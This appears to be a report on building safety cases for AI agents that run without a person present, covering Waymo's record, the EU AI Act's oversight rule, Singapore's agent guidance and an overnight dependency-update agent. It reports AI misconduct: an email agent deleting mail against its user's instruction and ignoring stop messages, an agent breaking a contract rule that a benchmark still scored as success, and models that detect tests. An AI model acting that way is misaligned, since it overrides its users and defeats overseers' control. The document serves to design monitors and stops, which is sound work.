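Waymo's model gives a single human response for each situation, although real people's responses vary. Schwall and colleagues acknowledge that some of the simulated collisions might not have happened in reality, and that some takeovers they counted as harmless might have ended in a crash if the other driver had been distracted. In the one simulated head-on collision, they assumed that the driver coming the wrong way was too impaired or tired to swerve.

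The second kind of error could matter more. More than 99.9% of takeovers led to no simulated contact. At least 27 did, so there were over 27,000 takeovers. If the simulation had wrongly shown no contact in one in a thousand of them, it would have missed about as many contacts as it found. The true error rate is probably much lower, because only a tiny fraction of takeovers had anything to do with safety. But Waymo's behaviour models are proprietary, so outsiders can't easily check this.

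Waymo ran its 2019 software rather than its latest version. Its engineers had already used the 2019 takeovers to improve the newer software, so it would have done well on them but not necessarily as well in new situations. Anthropic's test of its machine reviewer on 52 overeager actions had the same weakness.

The method also assumes that the software drives the same way whether or not somebody is in the driver's seat. This is reasonable for a car but less so for a language model, which may detect that it is in a test or may receive a message from its harness that nobody can approve its requests.

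### The rule of three

Even a perfect record without a driver proves less than one might expect. Suppose the chance of a certain event is p in each of n independent trials. The chance of seeing no events at all is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit on p is the value at which a clean record would have only a 5% chance:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

For small p, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so

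p ≈ 3/n.

This is called the rule of three. It gives the limit of about 0.4% (3/720) for the 720 prompt injections that failed against Claude Code.

The United States had 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles driven in 2013. In *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND report, Kalra and Paddock calculated how far self-driving cars would have to go without a death to show that they were no more deadly than human drivers. The rule of three gives 3 / 0.0000000109, or about 275 million miles. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years to cover that distance. If the cars caused deaths at about the human rate, measuring that rate to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles, or about 400 years for the same fleet.

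The 50,000 miles that California requires are far too few to show that a car is as safe as a human driver. If a car covered them without injuring anybody, its injury rate could still be as high as 6,000 per 100 million miles, about 78 times the human rate of 77 that Kalra and Paddock use. The mileage requirement can expose a bad system, but the argument that the system is safe has to come from the rest of the safety case.

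The rule applies only if the trials are alike as well as independent. In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a post to a mailing list for safety engineers, Strigini (2025) points out that the RAND calculation assumes that neither the system nor the way people use it changes. A company that updates its software halfway through 275 million miles has, strictly speaking, two shorter records. It can argue that the old miles still count because the update was small or made the car safer, but it would need evidence for that.

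### How Waymo justified driverless operation, and what followed

Waymo removed the safety driver before its cars had driven 275 million miles. Webb, Smith and colleagues (2020) write in *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* that neither simulation nor driving alone can support a confident decision to go ahead. The company combines them with staged tests on closed courses, which it also uses to check whether the simulator represents the car accurately. In 2023 Waymo staff described how this evidence fits into a safety case whose top claim is the absence of unreasonable risk, which is similar to the standard California now applies.

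Waymo also started with a small number of driverless rides. In early 2020, its Phoenix service gave between 1,000 and 2,000 rides a week, and only 5% to 10% of them had no driver. The company could therefore learn from about 50 to 200 driverless rides a week while safety drivers were still in the car for the rest.

By the end of June 2026, Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles with no human driver. It compares its crashes with those of people driving the same distance in the same areas, whoever was at fault:

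| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human drivers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% fewer |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% fewer |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% fewer |

The first row represents about three crashes, where human drivers would have had 58. Chance has a large effect on so small a count, so the true reduction could be anywhere from about 85% to 99%, which is still very large. The total distance is close to Kalra and Paddock's 275 million miles, but their figure is for miles driven without a death, and Waymo counts deaths and serious injuries together here. The software also changed many times over that distance.

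Human crash rates are harder to measure than Waymo's own. People don't report every crash to the police, so Waymo raises the human injury rate to account for the estimated 32% of injury crashes that go unreported. It doesn't adjust the human rates for serious injuries or airbag deployments, which probably makes the comparison less favorable to Waymo. The human figures exclude freeways. Quartz (2026) reports that analysts consider it a limitation that the cars drive only on urban roads mapped beforehand.

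The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) independently examined about 50 million of Waymo's driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. According to Benzinga's *Waymo Robotaxis Crashed 68% Less Than Human Drivers in Three Major Cities* (2026), the cars had 68% fewer police-reportable crashes than human drivers, although they had more in Austin.

*Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people*, from IIHS, notes that companies have to report their crashes to the federal government, but not their mileage or whether a human driver was aboard for those miles. Waymo volunteers this information. If a company doesn't, outsiders can't calculate its crash rate for driverless operation, even from a complete list of crashes. Similarly, a log of a software agent's harmful actions does little to support an assurance case for unattended sessions unless it also includes the total number of sessions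 and which ones a person attended.

Waymo says it judges readiness through its safety case, and it treats the crash figures as a check after the fact. It had little choice, because it could only collect driverless miles by removing the driver. The good record since then is strong evidence that Waymo was right to remove the driver, but weaker evidence for the method in general, since another company could write a similar safety case and do the work behind it badly.

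### A collision with nobody aboard

On 2 October 2023 a driver in San Francisco hit a woman and threw her into the path of a driverless car belonging to Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car braked, hit her and stopped. A safety driver probably couldn't have prevented the collision. But the car's software classified it as a side impact, and the car started to pull over, dragging the woman about 20 feet underneath it. She survived with serious injuries.

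Almost anyone in the driver's seat would have known that a person was under the car. Pulling over was supposed to reduce the danger, and it would have done so after a minor scrape. It caused harm here because the software had misidentified what had just happened, and no person was there to correct it.

Waymo's 2020 method wouldn't have captured an injury of this kind, because the simulations stop at the first impact. Schwall and colleagues justify this with police data showing that 99% of collisions between vehicles, and 95% of fatal ones, involve either no second collision or one no worse than the first. Those figures come from cars with human drivers, who usually don't drive on after hitting someone. California's draft rules now make the car's response after a crash a separate topic in the safety case.

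Because nobody was aboard, the company's recordings were also the main evidence of what the car had done. Cruise's first report to the federal regulator left out the dragging, and in 2024 the company admitted to filing a false report and agreed to pay a $500,000 fine. The DMV had suspended Cruise's driverless permits three weeks after the crash but left in place its permit for testing with a safety driver. Cruise therefore lost permission only for driverless operation, which the crash had put in doubt.

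### Where software agents differ

Driving is a bounded task because a company can specify the streets, speeds and weather its car can handle and keep it from driving in any other conditions. A coding agent may repair tests one night and move a database the next, and a clean record of repairing tests is poor evidence that it will move a database safely. An assurance case can limit the agent to a task as narrow as driving a fixed route, but this removes much of the reason for using a general-purpose agent.

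Self-driving companies also have a human safety record to compare their cars against. For agents, there is no accepted human rate for errors such as deleted databases per thousand working days, so "at least as safe as a person" can't be tied to a number. Whoever writes the assurance case has to choose a tolerable rate and defend it.

Agents do have one statistical advantage, which is that they can build up records very quickly. By the rule of three, 30,000 sessions without a harmful action put the rate below about 1 in 10,000, and a popular product can run that many in a short time. But a crash is hard to miss, whereas a leaked file may go unnoticed for months. If checks detect only a share d of the harmful sessions, a clean record limits the true rate to

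p ≈ 3/(dn).

With d at 10%, the same 30,000 sessions would only show that fewer than about 1 in 1,000 was harmful.

Other road users are mostly careless rather than hostile. Of the 47 contacts in Waymo's paper, one simulated contact involved somebody who seemed to be braking in front of the car on purpose. An agent that reads public text also has to withstand attackers. Their attempts aren't a random sample of past inputs, so the rule of three doesn't apply to them.

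The models behind AI agents change often, and a new one may behave differently on tasks that the old one handled well. Waymo keeps a library of recorded takeovers and runs each new version of its software through them. Agent developers can test new models on old sessions in a similar way, but a new model may diverge from the recording at the first step, and the rest of the recording is then of little use.

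A stationary car is usually safer than a moving one, despite what happened in San Francisco, and the company can send somebody to fetch it. No single way of stopping is safe for an AI agent in every task, so whoever writes the assurance case has to identify a safe stopping point for each one.

Agents are easier than cars to study after a human intervenes. When an operator refuses a command or interrupts a run, a tester can copy the files, replace the real tools with simulated ones and let the agent continue for hours, whereas Waymo could simulate only a few seconds. AISI did this when it used simulated tools to resume Mythos 5's attack on the open-source project. The copy doesn't include the people the agent would have dealt with. If the task involves emailing customers, the tester would need a model of how they reply, just as Waymo needed a model of how people brake.

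## The EU AI Act's human oversight rule and the power to stop an agent

California lets a car drive without a safety driver once the company has shown what will do the driver's jobs instead. By contrast, the European Union's AI Act requires that people be able to oversee every high-risk AI system while it is in use. An operator running an agent in a high-risk field can probably comply when nobody approves the agent's individual actions, but it is much harder to see how the operator could comply when nobody is available at all.

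### What Article 14 requires

The European Commission's *Article 14* requires high-risk systems to be designed so that people can oversee them effectively "during the period in which they are in use". This oversight is meant to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, including risks from reasonably foreseeable misuse.

The measures have to be in proportion to the system's risks, its level of autonomy and the context of use. The provider, which develops the system or puts it on the market, can build them in. It can also specify measures for the deployer, the organisation that uses the system. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people assigned to oversee the system must be able to:

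- understand what it can and can't do, and monitor it for anomalies;
- remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output;
- interpret its output correctly;
- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- intervene, or interrupt it with a "stop" button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state.

Article 14 requires something like approval of individual actions only for remote biometric identification, such as picking a suspect's face out of camera footage. The deployer can't act on an identification until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. This rule doesn't apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum uses if it would be disproportionate under EU or national law.

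The automation bias requirement is modest, because a person can know about the bias and still approve nearly everything. Human approvers caught few of the dangerous commands in Anthropic's experiment, so an assurance case would need evidence of what the overseers catch as well as a record of their training.

### Which agents it covers, and from when

Article 14 applies to stand-alone systems in listed fields, such as employment, education and credit assessment, and to AI built into products that have their own safety rules. It would normally cover an agent that ranks job applicants but not one that repairs failing tests in a code repository.

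Neither group has to comply yet. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), the amending regulation took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the duties for stand-alone systems were due to start. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a law firm's summary, lists the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for those in regulated products. The amendment did not change the wording of Article 14, so the guide to that article from AESIA, Spain's AI supervisor, is still relevant even though it is based on the June 2024 text.

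### Oversight without approval of each action

Monitoring, a stop function and limits on the agent's actions can satisfy a lenient reading of Article 14. The article lists what overseers must be able to do, but not how often they must do it. The two-person rule supports this reading because the legislators could have required people to confirm each decision in other cases too, but chose to do so only for biometric identification.

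On a strict reading, a system that no competent person is watching does not meet the duty, whatever its limits. A person who is asleep cannot monitor for anomalies or press a stop button. The requirement that oversight measures be proportionate to an agent's autonomy arguably supports this reading, because it could mean that a more autonomous agent needs more oversight.

Separating the provider's duties from the deployer's resolves part of this disagreement. Article 14 mainly covers how the provider designs the system. Article 26(2) requires the deployer to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them. Even if the provider supplies good monitoring and a working stop button, the deployer could therefore still break the law by assigning nobody to use them.

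The rule's wording gives little support to a general duty for a person to approve every action. But a stop button does little to satisfy the rule if nobody can press it. For many systems, it would probably be enough to have a person on call who receives an alert within minutes and can stop the agent remotely. A session with this arrangement would count as attended. Courts haven't settled the question because the duties don't apply yet.

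It also matters when the agent's output takes effect. Suppose an agent ranks 400 job applications overnight. If a recruiter reads the ranking at 9 a.m., before anyone hears from the company, she can still disregard or reverse it. If the agent sends rejections at 2 a.m., she can reverse them later, but some applicants may already have accepted other jobs. The deployer would then need to have somebody on call or block rejections until she has read the ranking.

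Reading the ranking isn't necessarily oversight either. *Human Oversight Is Not the Same as Human Approval*, a post on the Commission-hosted platform Futurium, distinguishes a record that oversight occurred from evidence of how it was carried out for a particular decision. In its example, a clinician overrides a confident AI recommendation, and six months later the hospital may be unable to show what the clinician saw or which version of the model made the recommendation.

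### Four messages to an email agent

In February 2026, a competent person watching an agent noticed a problem quickly but couldn't stop it. Summer Yue, a director of alignment at Meta, was using OpenClaw, the same open-source agent that the unauthorised Cline release had installed. OpenClaw ran on a Mac mini, and she gave it instructions through a messaging app.

In her account, which Willison reproduces, she asked the agent to check her inbox and suggest what to archive or delete, but to take no action until she told it to. This had worked on a small test inbox. Her real inbox was large enough to trigger compaction, in which the software shortens the earlier conversation to make room. Her instruction disappeared, and the agent began deleting her email.

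Her screenshot shows that she sent the agent four messages in about three minutes. At 6:00 p.m. she asked what it was doing, then wrote "Do not do that", "Stop don't do anything" and "STOP OPENCLAW". The deletions continued, so she ran to the computer. In a message quoted in IBTimes UK's *Meta AI Director Runs to Mac Mini Like She's 'Defusing a Bomb'*, she told the agent that it hadn't stopped "until I killed all the processes on the host".

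OpenClaw's code may explain why Yue's messages did not stop the agent. The code change *fix(auto-reply): expand standalone stop phrases* shows that, in the earlier version, a run ended only if the user sent the command "/stop" or a message consisting solely of "stop", "esc", "abort", "wait", "exit" or "interrupt". None of Yue's messages did, so if she was running that version, the software would have treated them as ordinary conversation, and "stop" alone would probably have worked.

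Test release 2026.2.24 added all three of her commands to the list. The release notes don't mention her (OpenClaw, 2026), but the phrases are so close to hers that the incident probably prompted the change. Many natural ways of asking the agent to stop are still missing. For example, "Stop deleting my emails" isn't on the list, and by default such a message only steers the model when it next runs, according to OpenClaw's *Chat commands, aborting tasks, and stopping a run*.

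Yue called it a "rookie mistake" and said weeks of success with the test inbox had made her overconfident, according to Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*. Those weeks tested the agent only on a small inbox, where compaction never removed the instruction. Afterwards the agent apologised and saved a hard rule to its memory that it must show a plan and get approval before acting. That rule still depends on the model following it, whereas a mail tool that required Yue's confirmation for every deletion would have prevented unapproved deletions even after compaction.

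### Asking the model, ending the process and cutting off access

Several quite different things can count as stopping an agent:

| Way of stopping | What it depends on | What may continue |
|---|---|---|
| Asking the model to stop | The model receiving the message and complying | Everything |
| A stop command that the harness handles | The harness recognising the command | Programs the agent started in the background |
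| Ending the agent's processes | Access to the computer | Jobs on other computers, and scheduled restarts |
| Withdrawing its credentials | Knowing which credentials it has | Work on the local computer |

Yue tried the first method by mistake, thinking she was giving a command. OpenClaw's stop command also ends any sub-agents that the run has started. But according to OpenClaw's documentation, the user ends a background program by asking the agent to run a command that kills it, so stopping it depends on the model again.

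Revoking an agent's credentials works from anywhere and doesn't require the agent's cooperation. If Yue could have used her phone to revoke OpenClaw's access through her mail provider, she might have protected the remaining email. But somebody has to revoke the right credential and check that it no longer works, which Cline failed to do with its release token.

Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) recommends a design that makes this easier. In IMDA's *Case Study* (2026), on deploying OpenClaw safely, the agent never receives a real credential, so it can't keep a copy. It sends each request with a placeholder, which a separate service replaces with a short-lived credential from a secure store. To cut the agent off, an operator stops that service from supplying credentials.

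IMDA also wants the kill switch, the limits on outgoing traffic and the logging to run in a separate system that the agent can't reach or change. An agent that can edit its own stop function could disable it by accident while trying to finish a task.

None of these methods guarantees the "safe state" that Article 14 mentions. Yue's inbox was safe as soon as the deletions stopped, but the agent that pauses a backup while moving data to a new service would leave the data unprotected if somebody ended its process halfway through. For such a task, the stop procedure has to restart the backup as well as end the run.

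### A stop that doesn't wait for a person

Suppose an agent does r harmful actions a minute, a person takes n minutes to notice, and then needs s minutes to stop it. The number of harmful actions is

L = r(n + s).

If an agent deletes 50 emails a minute, and its owner takes one minute to notice (n) and five more to reach the computer and stop it (s), she loses 300 emails. If the deletions begin at midnight and she wakes at 7 a.m., n is 420 minutes, and she could lose 21,000 emails before she heads for the computer. A better stop button reduces only s. In AISI's July test, s was at most an hour, but n was up to three days.

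An unattended agent therefore needs a trigger that stops it automatically. If the mail service refuses further deletions after the twentieth in a run, the owner loses at most 20 emails in that run, even at night. Other triggers could be a time limit, a spending limit, an attempt to reach a forbidden system, or a set number of refusals by a machine reviewer. Short-lived credentials can serve the same purpose if the service renews them only while its checks are passing. The agent's access then expires if the monitor breaks or loses its connection, so the arrangement fails closed.

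A trigger can also stop harmless work. One that misfires on average once in 2,000 actions would halt about 39% of 1,000-action runs (1 − 0.9995¹⁰⁰⁰). If restarting is slow or risky, people will be tempted to raise the threshold or switch the trigger off.

Stopping an agent limits harm that builds up over many actions. It does little when an agent leaks a customer database in one request, because there are no later harmful actions to prevent. A rule or reviewer has to block that request before it runs.

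An automatic stop would fit Article 14 as a measure the provider builds in, but it probably wouldn't be sufficient by itself, because the article lists what people must be able to do. A deployer could add a person who receives the alert, decides whether the agent may continue, and can also stop it when no trigger has fired.

### Singapore's checkpoints

Singapore has written official guidance specifically for agents. MDDI's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) announced it in January, and IMDA revised it in May after feedback from more than 60 companies. The framework is voluntary, according to Conventus Law, although organisations remain legally accountable for their agents.

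IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) starts from the view that continuous human oversight of every agent is impractical at scale. It recommends human approval at significant checkpoints, such as permanent deletions, payments, messages to outsiders and behaviour that is out of the ordinary. One of its case studies shows how a company might choose them. Dayos, an automation company, sorted its internal IT requests by how bad a mistake would be, whether somebody could undo it, and whether a person could realistically review each step:

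| Requests | Example | What the agent does |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | Password resets | Acts without an engineer, and a reviewer audits a sample every two weeks |
| 30% | Repairing a failed connection between systems | Diagnoses the fault, but an engineer approves the repair |
| 10% | Changes to production systems | Nothing |

The agent could handle the first group overnight, provided the employee who made the request is there to confirm the result. A two-week wait for an audit is tolerable only if every action in the group is reversible. A password reset for the wrong person might not be, because somebody could use the account before the audit.

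IMDA also recommends auditing the approvers and suggests tracking how often they reject or change an action and how quickly they answer, since few rejections or fast answers may mean they are approving by reflex. Like the acceptance rate for Claude Code's prompts, neither figure measures what share of dangerous requests the approvers catch unless testers also plant such requests.

For accountability, IMDA wants each agent to have its own identity, tied to a supervising agent, a person or a department. It also wants organisations to divide responsibilities among their leaders, product teams, security staff and users. These measures make it easier to find out afterwards who should have acted, but they don't ensure that anyone is on duty to stop an agent in the middle of the night.

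For that case, IMDA recommends refusing an agent's action by default when its human supervisors are unreachable. For serious alerts, it suggests halting the agent until a person can review the alert. Article 14 doesn't specify what should happen when the overseer fails to answer. IMDA's default would have protected Yue's inbox if the mail tool had enforced it, because the deletions would have waited for an approval that she never gave.

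IMDA advises testing this before deployment. A tester can ask OpenClaw to "clean up the folder", check that it shows a preview and waits for permission, then refuse and see what it does. Yue's case suggests repeating the test on a folder large enough to trigger compaction.

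## Which arguments carry over, and an example case for an unattended agent

IMDA's advice to refuse an action when no supervisor is reachable replaces one thing that an operator does. An author who wants to let an agent run all night has to go through every other argument in the old assurance case too. Three of the usual ones fail when nobody is present, and the rest hold only under conditions:

| Argument | Evidence | With nobody present | What the new case needs |
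|---|---|---|---|
| A person approves dangerous actions | Claude Code's testers blocked 13.6% of them | Fails | A machine reviewer with a measured catch rate, or a rule that refuses the action |
| The operator's wishes are known | Claude Code's reviewer missed far less when the request stated its limits; strangers could instruct Cline's agent | Carries over if somebody writes down every restriction beforehand | Restrictions that software outside the model enforces |
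| Someone will notice | Anthropic's deleted jobs; test runs that reached real systems | Fails during the run | A monitor that can act by itself, and complete logs |
| Someone can stop it | Waymo's safety drivers prevented over half of contacts; Summer Yue couldn't stop OpenClaw from her phone | Fails | An automatic stop that leaves a safe state, plus a person on call where Article 14 applies |
| The sandbox limits harm | Codex's scheduled runs fail at the boundary; Anthropic's test environment had an internet connection nobody knew about | Carries over if testers have checked the boundary | Tests that include shared storage and permitted addresses |
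| Effects can be undone | Codex's pull requests wait until morning, but leaked data is gone | Carries over for effects that wait | A block on all the others |
| The model is incapable of the harm | Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4 | Carries over if the tests allowed as much time and as many attempts as real use | New tests for each more capable model |
| The model is disposed to behave well | Claude Mythos 5 in AISI's test; newer models that suspect they are in a test | Carries over weakly | Safeguards that work even if this is false |

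### Evidence about a different system

Each condition in the table needs its own argument. Like Zhu and Cai, Huang (2026) argues in *Organising Trajectory Evidence for Language-Model Agent Assurance* that evidence about one configured system doesn't automatically carry over to another.

Huang illustrates this with 456 recorded runs of a customer service agent for a telephone company. In 32 of them, the agent had seen a record showing that a line's contract had ended, so it was not allowed to restore the line. It restored the line in 30 of those runs, and the benchmark scored 22 of the 30 as successes. Huang then replayed the recordings through a gate, software that refuses forbidden calls before they run, and the gate rejected all 30 calls. The agent can't break this rule as long as every such call goes through the gate and the gate has the record. But the recordings don't show what the agent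 would have done after a refusal, so they aren't evidence about how it would follow the other rules.

Removing an operator is a change of the same kind. It can weaken even an argument that seems to concern only the model, such as that the model is incapable of a certain harm. Developers often test this by dividing a dangerous task into steps and starting the agent at each one. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) considers an agent that fails all ten attempts at each of four steps. If every failure sends the agent back to the beginning, this record supports the claim, at 97.5% confidence, that the agent's chance of completing the task stays below 1% for up to 169 attempts at single steps. If the agent keeps the steps it has already completed, the record supports that claim for only 10 attempts.

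An agent that saves notes and files from one night to the next resembles the second kind. If an operator closes each session and clears the files, the agent is closer to the first kind. So the same tests could justify months of attended use but only a few nights of unattended use. The calculation also assumes that the agent is no more likely to succeed at a step in real use than it was in the test, which the test can't confirm.

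### An agent that updates dependencies overnight

Most programs use packages of other people's code, called dependencies, and somebody has to keep them up to date. Suppose a company has 100 code repositories, and at 2 a.m. a scheduled job starts an agent for each one. The agent looks for new versions of the dependencies, edits the file that lists them, adapts the code if an update breaks something, and runs the tests. A separate job, which runs neither the agent nor any new package, then opens a pull request. Nobody is available until 9 a.m., when the maintainers start to review the pull requests and merge or reject them.

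This is ordinary work for a coding agent, but it can do harm. *Towards a Benchmark for Dependency Decision-Making* (Singla, Çakar and colleagues, 2026) compared dependency changes in 33,596 pull requests by agents and 6,618 by people. When agents added or updated a package, they chose a version with a publicly known vulnerability 2.46% of the time, compared with 1.64% for people. A patched version was already available for 86.58% of the agents' vulnerable choices. In total, the agents' changes fixed 826 vulnerabilities and introduced 924, while people's changes fixed 1,975 and introduced 659. The agents and people may have had different tasks, so people might not have done better on the agents' work. A program can pass all its tests with a vulnerable package installed, so passing tests are poor evidence that an update is safe.

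The top claim might be: "This version of the agent, with the listed tools and permissions, is acceptably safe for proposing dependency updates in these 100 repositories while nobody is available." Here "acceptably safe" means that fewer than 1 run in 10,000 causes harm that the maintainers can't undo before it affects anyone outside the team. The head of engineering has agreed to this limit and is accountable for the result. Six sub-claims support the top claim:

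| Subject | Sub-claim | Evidence | Strongest defeater |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions | A written policy contains every restriction the agent needs, and a script rejects any proposal that breaks it | Tests that submit a forbidden change for each rule | The policy leaves out a restriction that nobody thought of |
| Access | The job can reach only a fresh copy of one repository and a read-only store of packages, and it holds no passwords or keys | Testers take the agent's place and try to reach anything else | A file left in shared storage reaches another job that does hold keys |
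| Review | No update enters the main code until the script, a machine reviewer and a maintainer have passed it | Planted bad updates, and the share that each reviewer catches | A new version contains malicious code that nobody has reported yet |
| Detection | A monitor outside the job records every attempt to leave the sandbox and raises an alarm | Planted attempts, and the time to each alarm | Some harm causes neither an error nor unusual traffic |
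| Stopping | The job ends after an hour, after any attempt to leave the sandbox, or if the monitor stops responding | Testers end the job at every step and inspect what remains | A program that the job started keeps running elsewhere |
| Recovery | Maintainers can restore the previous version within an hour | Timed rehearsals in real repositories | A merged package steals data, and restoring the old version doesn't bring the data back |

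Testing cannot prove that the policy is complete, but the author can narrow the claim, for example by limiting the agent to minor updates and leaving major ones, which are more likely to break a program, to people. Some security repairs would then have to wait for a maintainer. In the study by Singla and colleagues, 36.8% of the vulnerable versions that agents chose needed a major upgrade to reach a patched release.

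The script matters because a written instruction to the agent may not be enough. *YUL* (2026) describes a security guide that recommends telling coding agents to "prefer the latest stable release", and argues that a prompt can't enforce this. The paper's own system blocks out-of-date versions. Of 42 runs in which a Claude Opus model had used an out-of-date version, 39 ended on the latest release.

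For an overnight agent, however, always taking the latest release could be a mistake. The unauthorised release of Cline was the latest version for about eight hours. The policy could require a version to have been public for a week, which gives other people time to discover a problem. A week is a long wait for an urgent security fix, but an automatic exception would let an attacker bypass the rule by labelling a malicious release as urgent. The agent could propose urgent fixes separately for a maintainer to decide on in the morning.

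The review claim is strongest for vulnerabilities already reported. Singla and colleagues used a public database to identify vulnerable versions and counted only problems disclosed before each pull request, so a script that checked the same database could in principle have flagged every one. The script couldn't flag new malicious code, and a maintainer who sees only a changed version number probably wouldn't notice it either. The waiting period reduces this risk but doesn't remove it. Gohar and colleagues recommend recording each safeguard's limits, the remaining risk and the events that should prompt someone to reconsider the defeater. Here, one such event would be the discovery of a malicious package that had stayed public for more than a week.

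The maintainers may also have too much to read. If all 100 repositories need updates and each pull request takes five minutes, reading them takes more than eight hours. The author shouldn't assume a high catch rate at that workload, and should plant bad updates on busy days as well as quiet ones.

The monitor can't rely on error messages alone for detection. *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) found that when its customer service agents broke an airline's rules, the tools returned no errors. A monitor could instead compare everything the job did, including the files it changed and the addresses it contacted, with a list of permitted effects. That still wouldn't catch a permitted change made for a harmful purpose.

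Stopping the agent is comparatively easy because the unfinished work is a copy that somebody can delete. An agent that moved a live database overnight would need a much more complicated claim about stopping it.

### What 5,000 attended sessions show

Suppose developers have used this agent for dependency updates in 5,000 attended sessions. They saw no harm, but they intervened 20 times. By the rule of three, the 95% upper limit on the rate of harm for the agent and operator together is 3/5,000, or 0.06%.

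Without the operator, some of those 20 sessions might have ended in harm. If all of them would have, the estimated rate for unattended running is 20/5,000, or 0.4%. The 95% upper limit is higher. It is the rate at which a record with 20 or fewer harms would have only a 5% chance. If λ is the expected number of harms in 5,000 sessions, then

Σ (from k = 0 to 20) e^(−λ) λᵏ / k! = 0.05,

which gives λ ≈ 29. The upper limit is therefore 29/5,000, or 0.58%, nearly ten times the naive figure.

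The author could narrow this range by replaying each intervention with simulated tools, much as Waymo simulated what would have happened after each takeover. If the replays were accurate and 5 of the 20 ended in harm, the upper limit would be about 10.5/5,000, or 0.21%. That is still 21 times the limit in the top claim.

The operators may also have helped in ways other than intervening. Suppose they answered a question from the agent in another 1,000 sessions. Nobody knows what the agent would have done without an answer. Counting all 1,000 as possible harms would raise the upper limit to about 21%, which is too high to be useful. Replaying those sessions too, with nobody answering, would be better.

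To show directly that the rate is below 1 in 10,000, the company would need about 30,000 unattended runs without harm, which would take 300 nights with 100 repositories. A single harmful run would raise the requirement to about 47,400. For a less demanding target, *CORE-RL* (2026) calculates that showing a failure rate below 5% at 90% confidence takes 45 runs with no failures, 77 with one and 132 with three.

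Testing the reviewer takes far fewer trials, because testers can plant the dangerous actions instead of waiting for them. If a reviewer misses 5% of dangerous actions, the chance that it catches 59 in a row is 0.95⁵⁹, or 4.8%. Catching all 59 therefore shows, at 95% confidence, that the miss rate is below 5%. If the reviewer misses one, the testers need 93 planted actions in total to show the same thing. *Scan the Skill, Govern the Action* (Taneja and Weber, 2026) uses the same formula to criticise the common rule that ten clean approvals are enough to let an agent act alone. At 95% confidence, ten clean approvals show only that the failure rate is below 25.9%.

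All of these limits depend on three assumptions: the runs are independent, the tasks stay the same, and somebody detects every harm.

Independence is doubtful whenever runs have something in common. Huang's 456 recordings cover 114 tasks, with four runs of each, and one of the rules was never broken. The upper limit on how often that rule is violated is 0.66% if the runs are independent, but 2.6% if only the tasks are. The problem could be much worse for the dependency agent, because one malicious package might affect all 100 repositories on the same night. If only the nights are independent, 300 clean nights show that harm occurs on fewer than about 1% of nights, which is a far weaker claim than 1 run in 10,000.

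The tasks may also differ from those in the attended sessions. Developers choose when to use an agent and may have done the hardest updates themselves, whereas the nightly job attempts every update the policy allows.

If the company's checks find only half of the harmful runs, it needs 60,000 clean runs instead of 30,000.

Even a sound limit of 1 in 10,000 may not be very reassuring, because the company makes 36,500 runs a year. A rate right at the limit would mean three or four harmful runs a year and a 97% chance of at least one. Taneja and Weber therefore advise starting from the number of failures an organisation will tolerate over a whole period. If the head of engineering would accept one harmful run in ten years, the company would need about 1.1 million clean runs to demonstrate that rate. In practice, the argument therefore has to rest mainly on the sandbox and the delay before merging.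 The session record can show that these have failed, but it can't establish so low a rate.

### An order for gathering the evidence

The company can begin with runs in which the agent works on copies of the repositories and its pull requests go into a folder from which nobody merges. These runs show how often the agent breaks the policy or tries to leave its sandbox, and the company can carry out many of them at once. They don't show what an update would do after somebody merged it.

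Planted tests come next, before any output takes effect. Testers submit dangerous updates to the reviewers, place instructions to the agent in a package's release notes, try to leave the sandbox themselves, and stop the job at each step. They need about 59 planted updates for each kind of danger they want to make a claim about, because a reviewer that recognises 59 versions with known vulnerabilities might still miss a malicious installation script.

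The company could then release the agent in ten low-stakes repositories, with a maintainer reviewing every pull request. The approval records from this stage would again reflect the agent and the maintainer together, and Taneja and Weber know of no way to work out the agent's own failure rate from such records alone.

Counting rejections as failures and planting bad updates to measure what share the maintainers catch both help estimate how many bad pull requests the agent proposes. If the maintainers reject 20 of the agent's bad pull requests during the trial and catch 60% of the planted ones, the agent probably proposed about 33 (20/0.6), of which about 13 got through. This assumes the real problems are about as hard to spot as the planted ones.

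After that, the company can extend the agent to all 100 repositories. If it tests each repository separately at 95% confidence, about five of 100 agents with failure rates just above the limit would qualify by chance. A stricter test for each repository would reduce that number.

Extending the agent to merge some updates automatically would require a new top claim, because the present one depends on a maintainer's review. Taneja and Weber, whose company sells software that controls agents' actions, sort actions into 33 kinds and never let 13 of them become automatic, however good the record. These 13 include deploying, deleting repositories and reading stored passwords. They argue that a clean record doesn't make an irreversible action reversible. For the other 20 they propose thresholds from 29 to 149 clean runs, though their own product still uses a default of ten for all of them.

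### Changes that void the case

An assurance case for an agent also needs an end date. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* recommends asking developers to justify how long a case remains valid, and says that the case should explain what observed behaviour would invalidate it. For the dependency agent, the author might write down these conditions:

| Change | Evidence to replace |
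|---|---|
| A new model for the agent | The session record, and the planted tests of the agent's behaviour |
| A new model for the machine reviewer | The reviewer's catch rates |
| A new tool or permission | The tests of access, stopping and recovery |
| A new source of packages | The tests of instructions, access and review |
| Automatic merging | The whole case, since the top claim has changed |
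| A harmful run, or a planted attack that succeeds | Everything that supports the claim that failed |
| The end date | Anything that the author can't show is still current |

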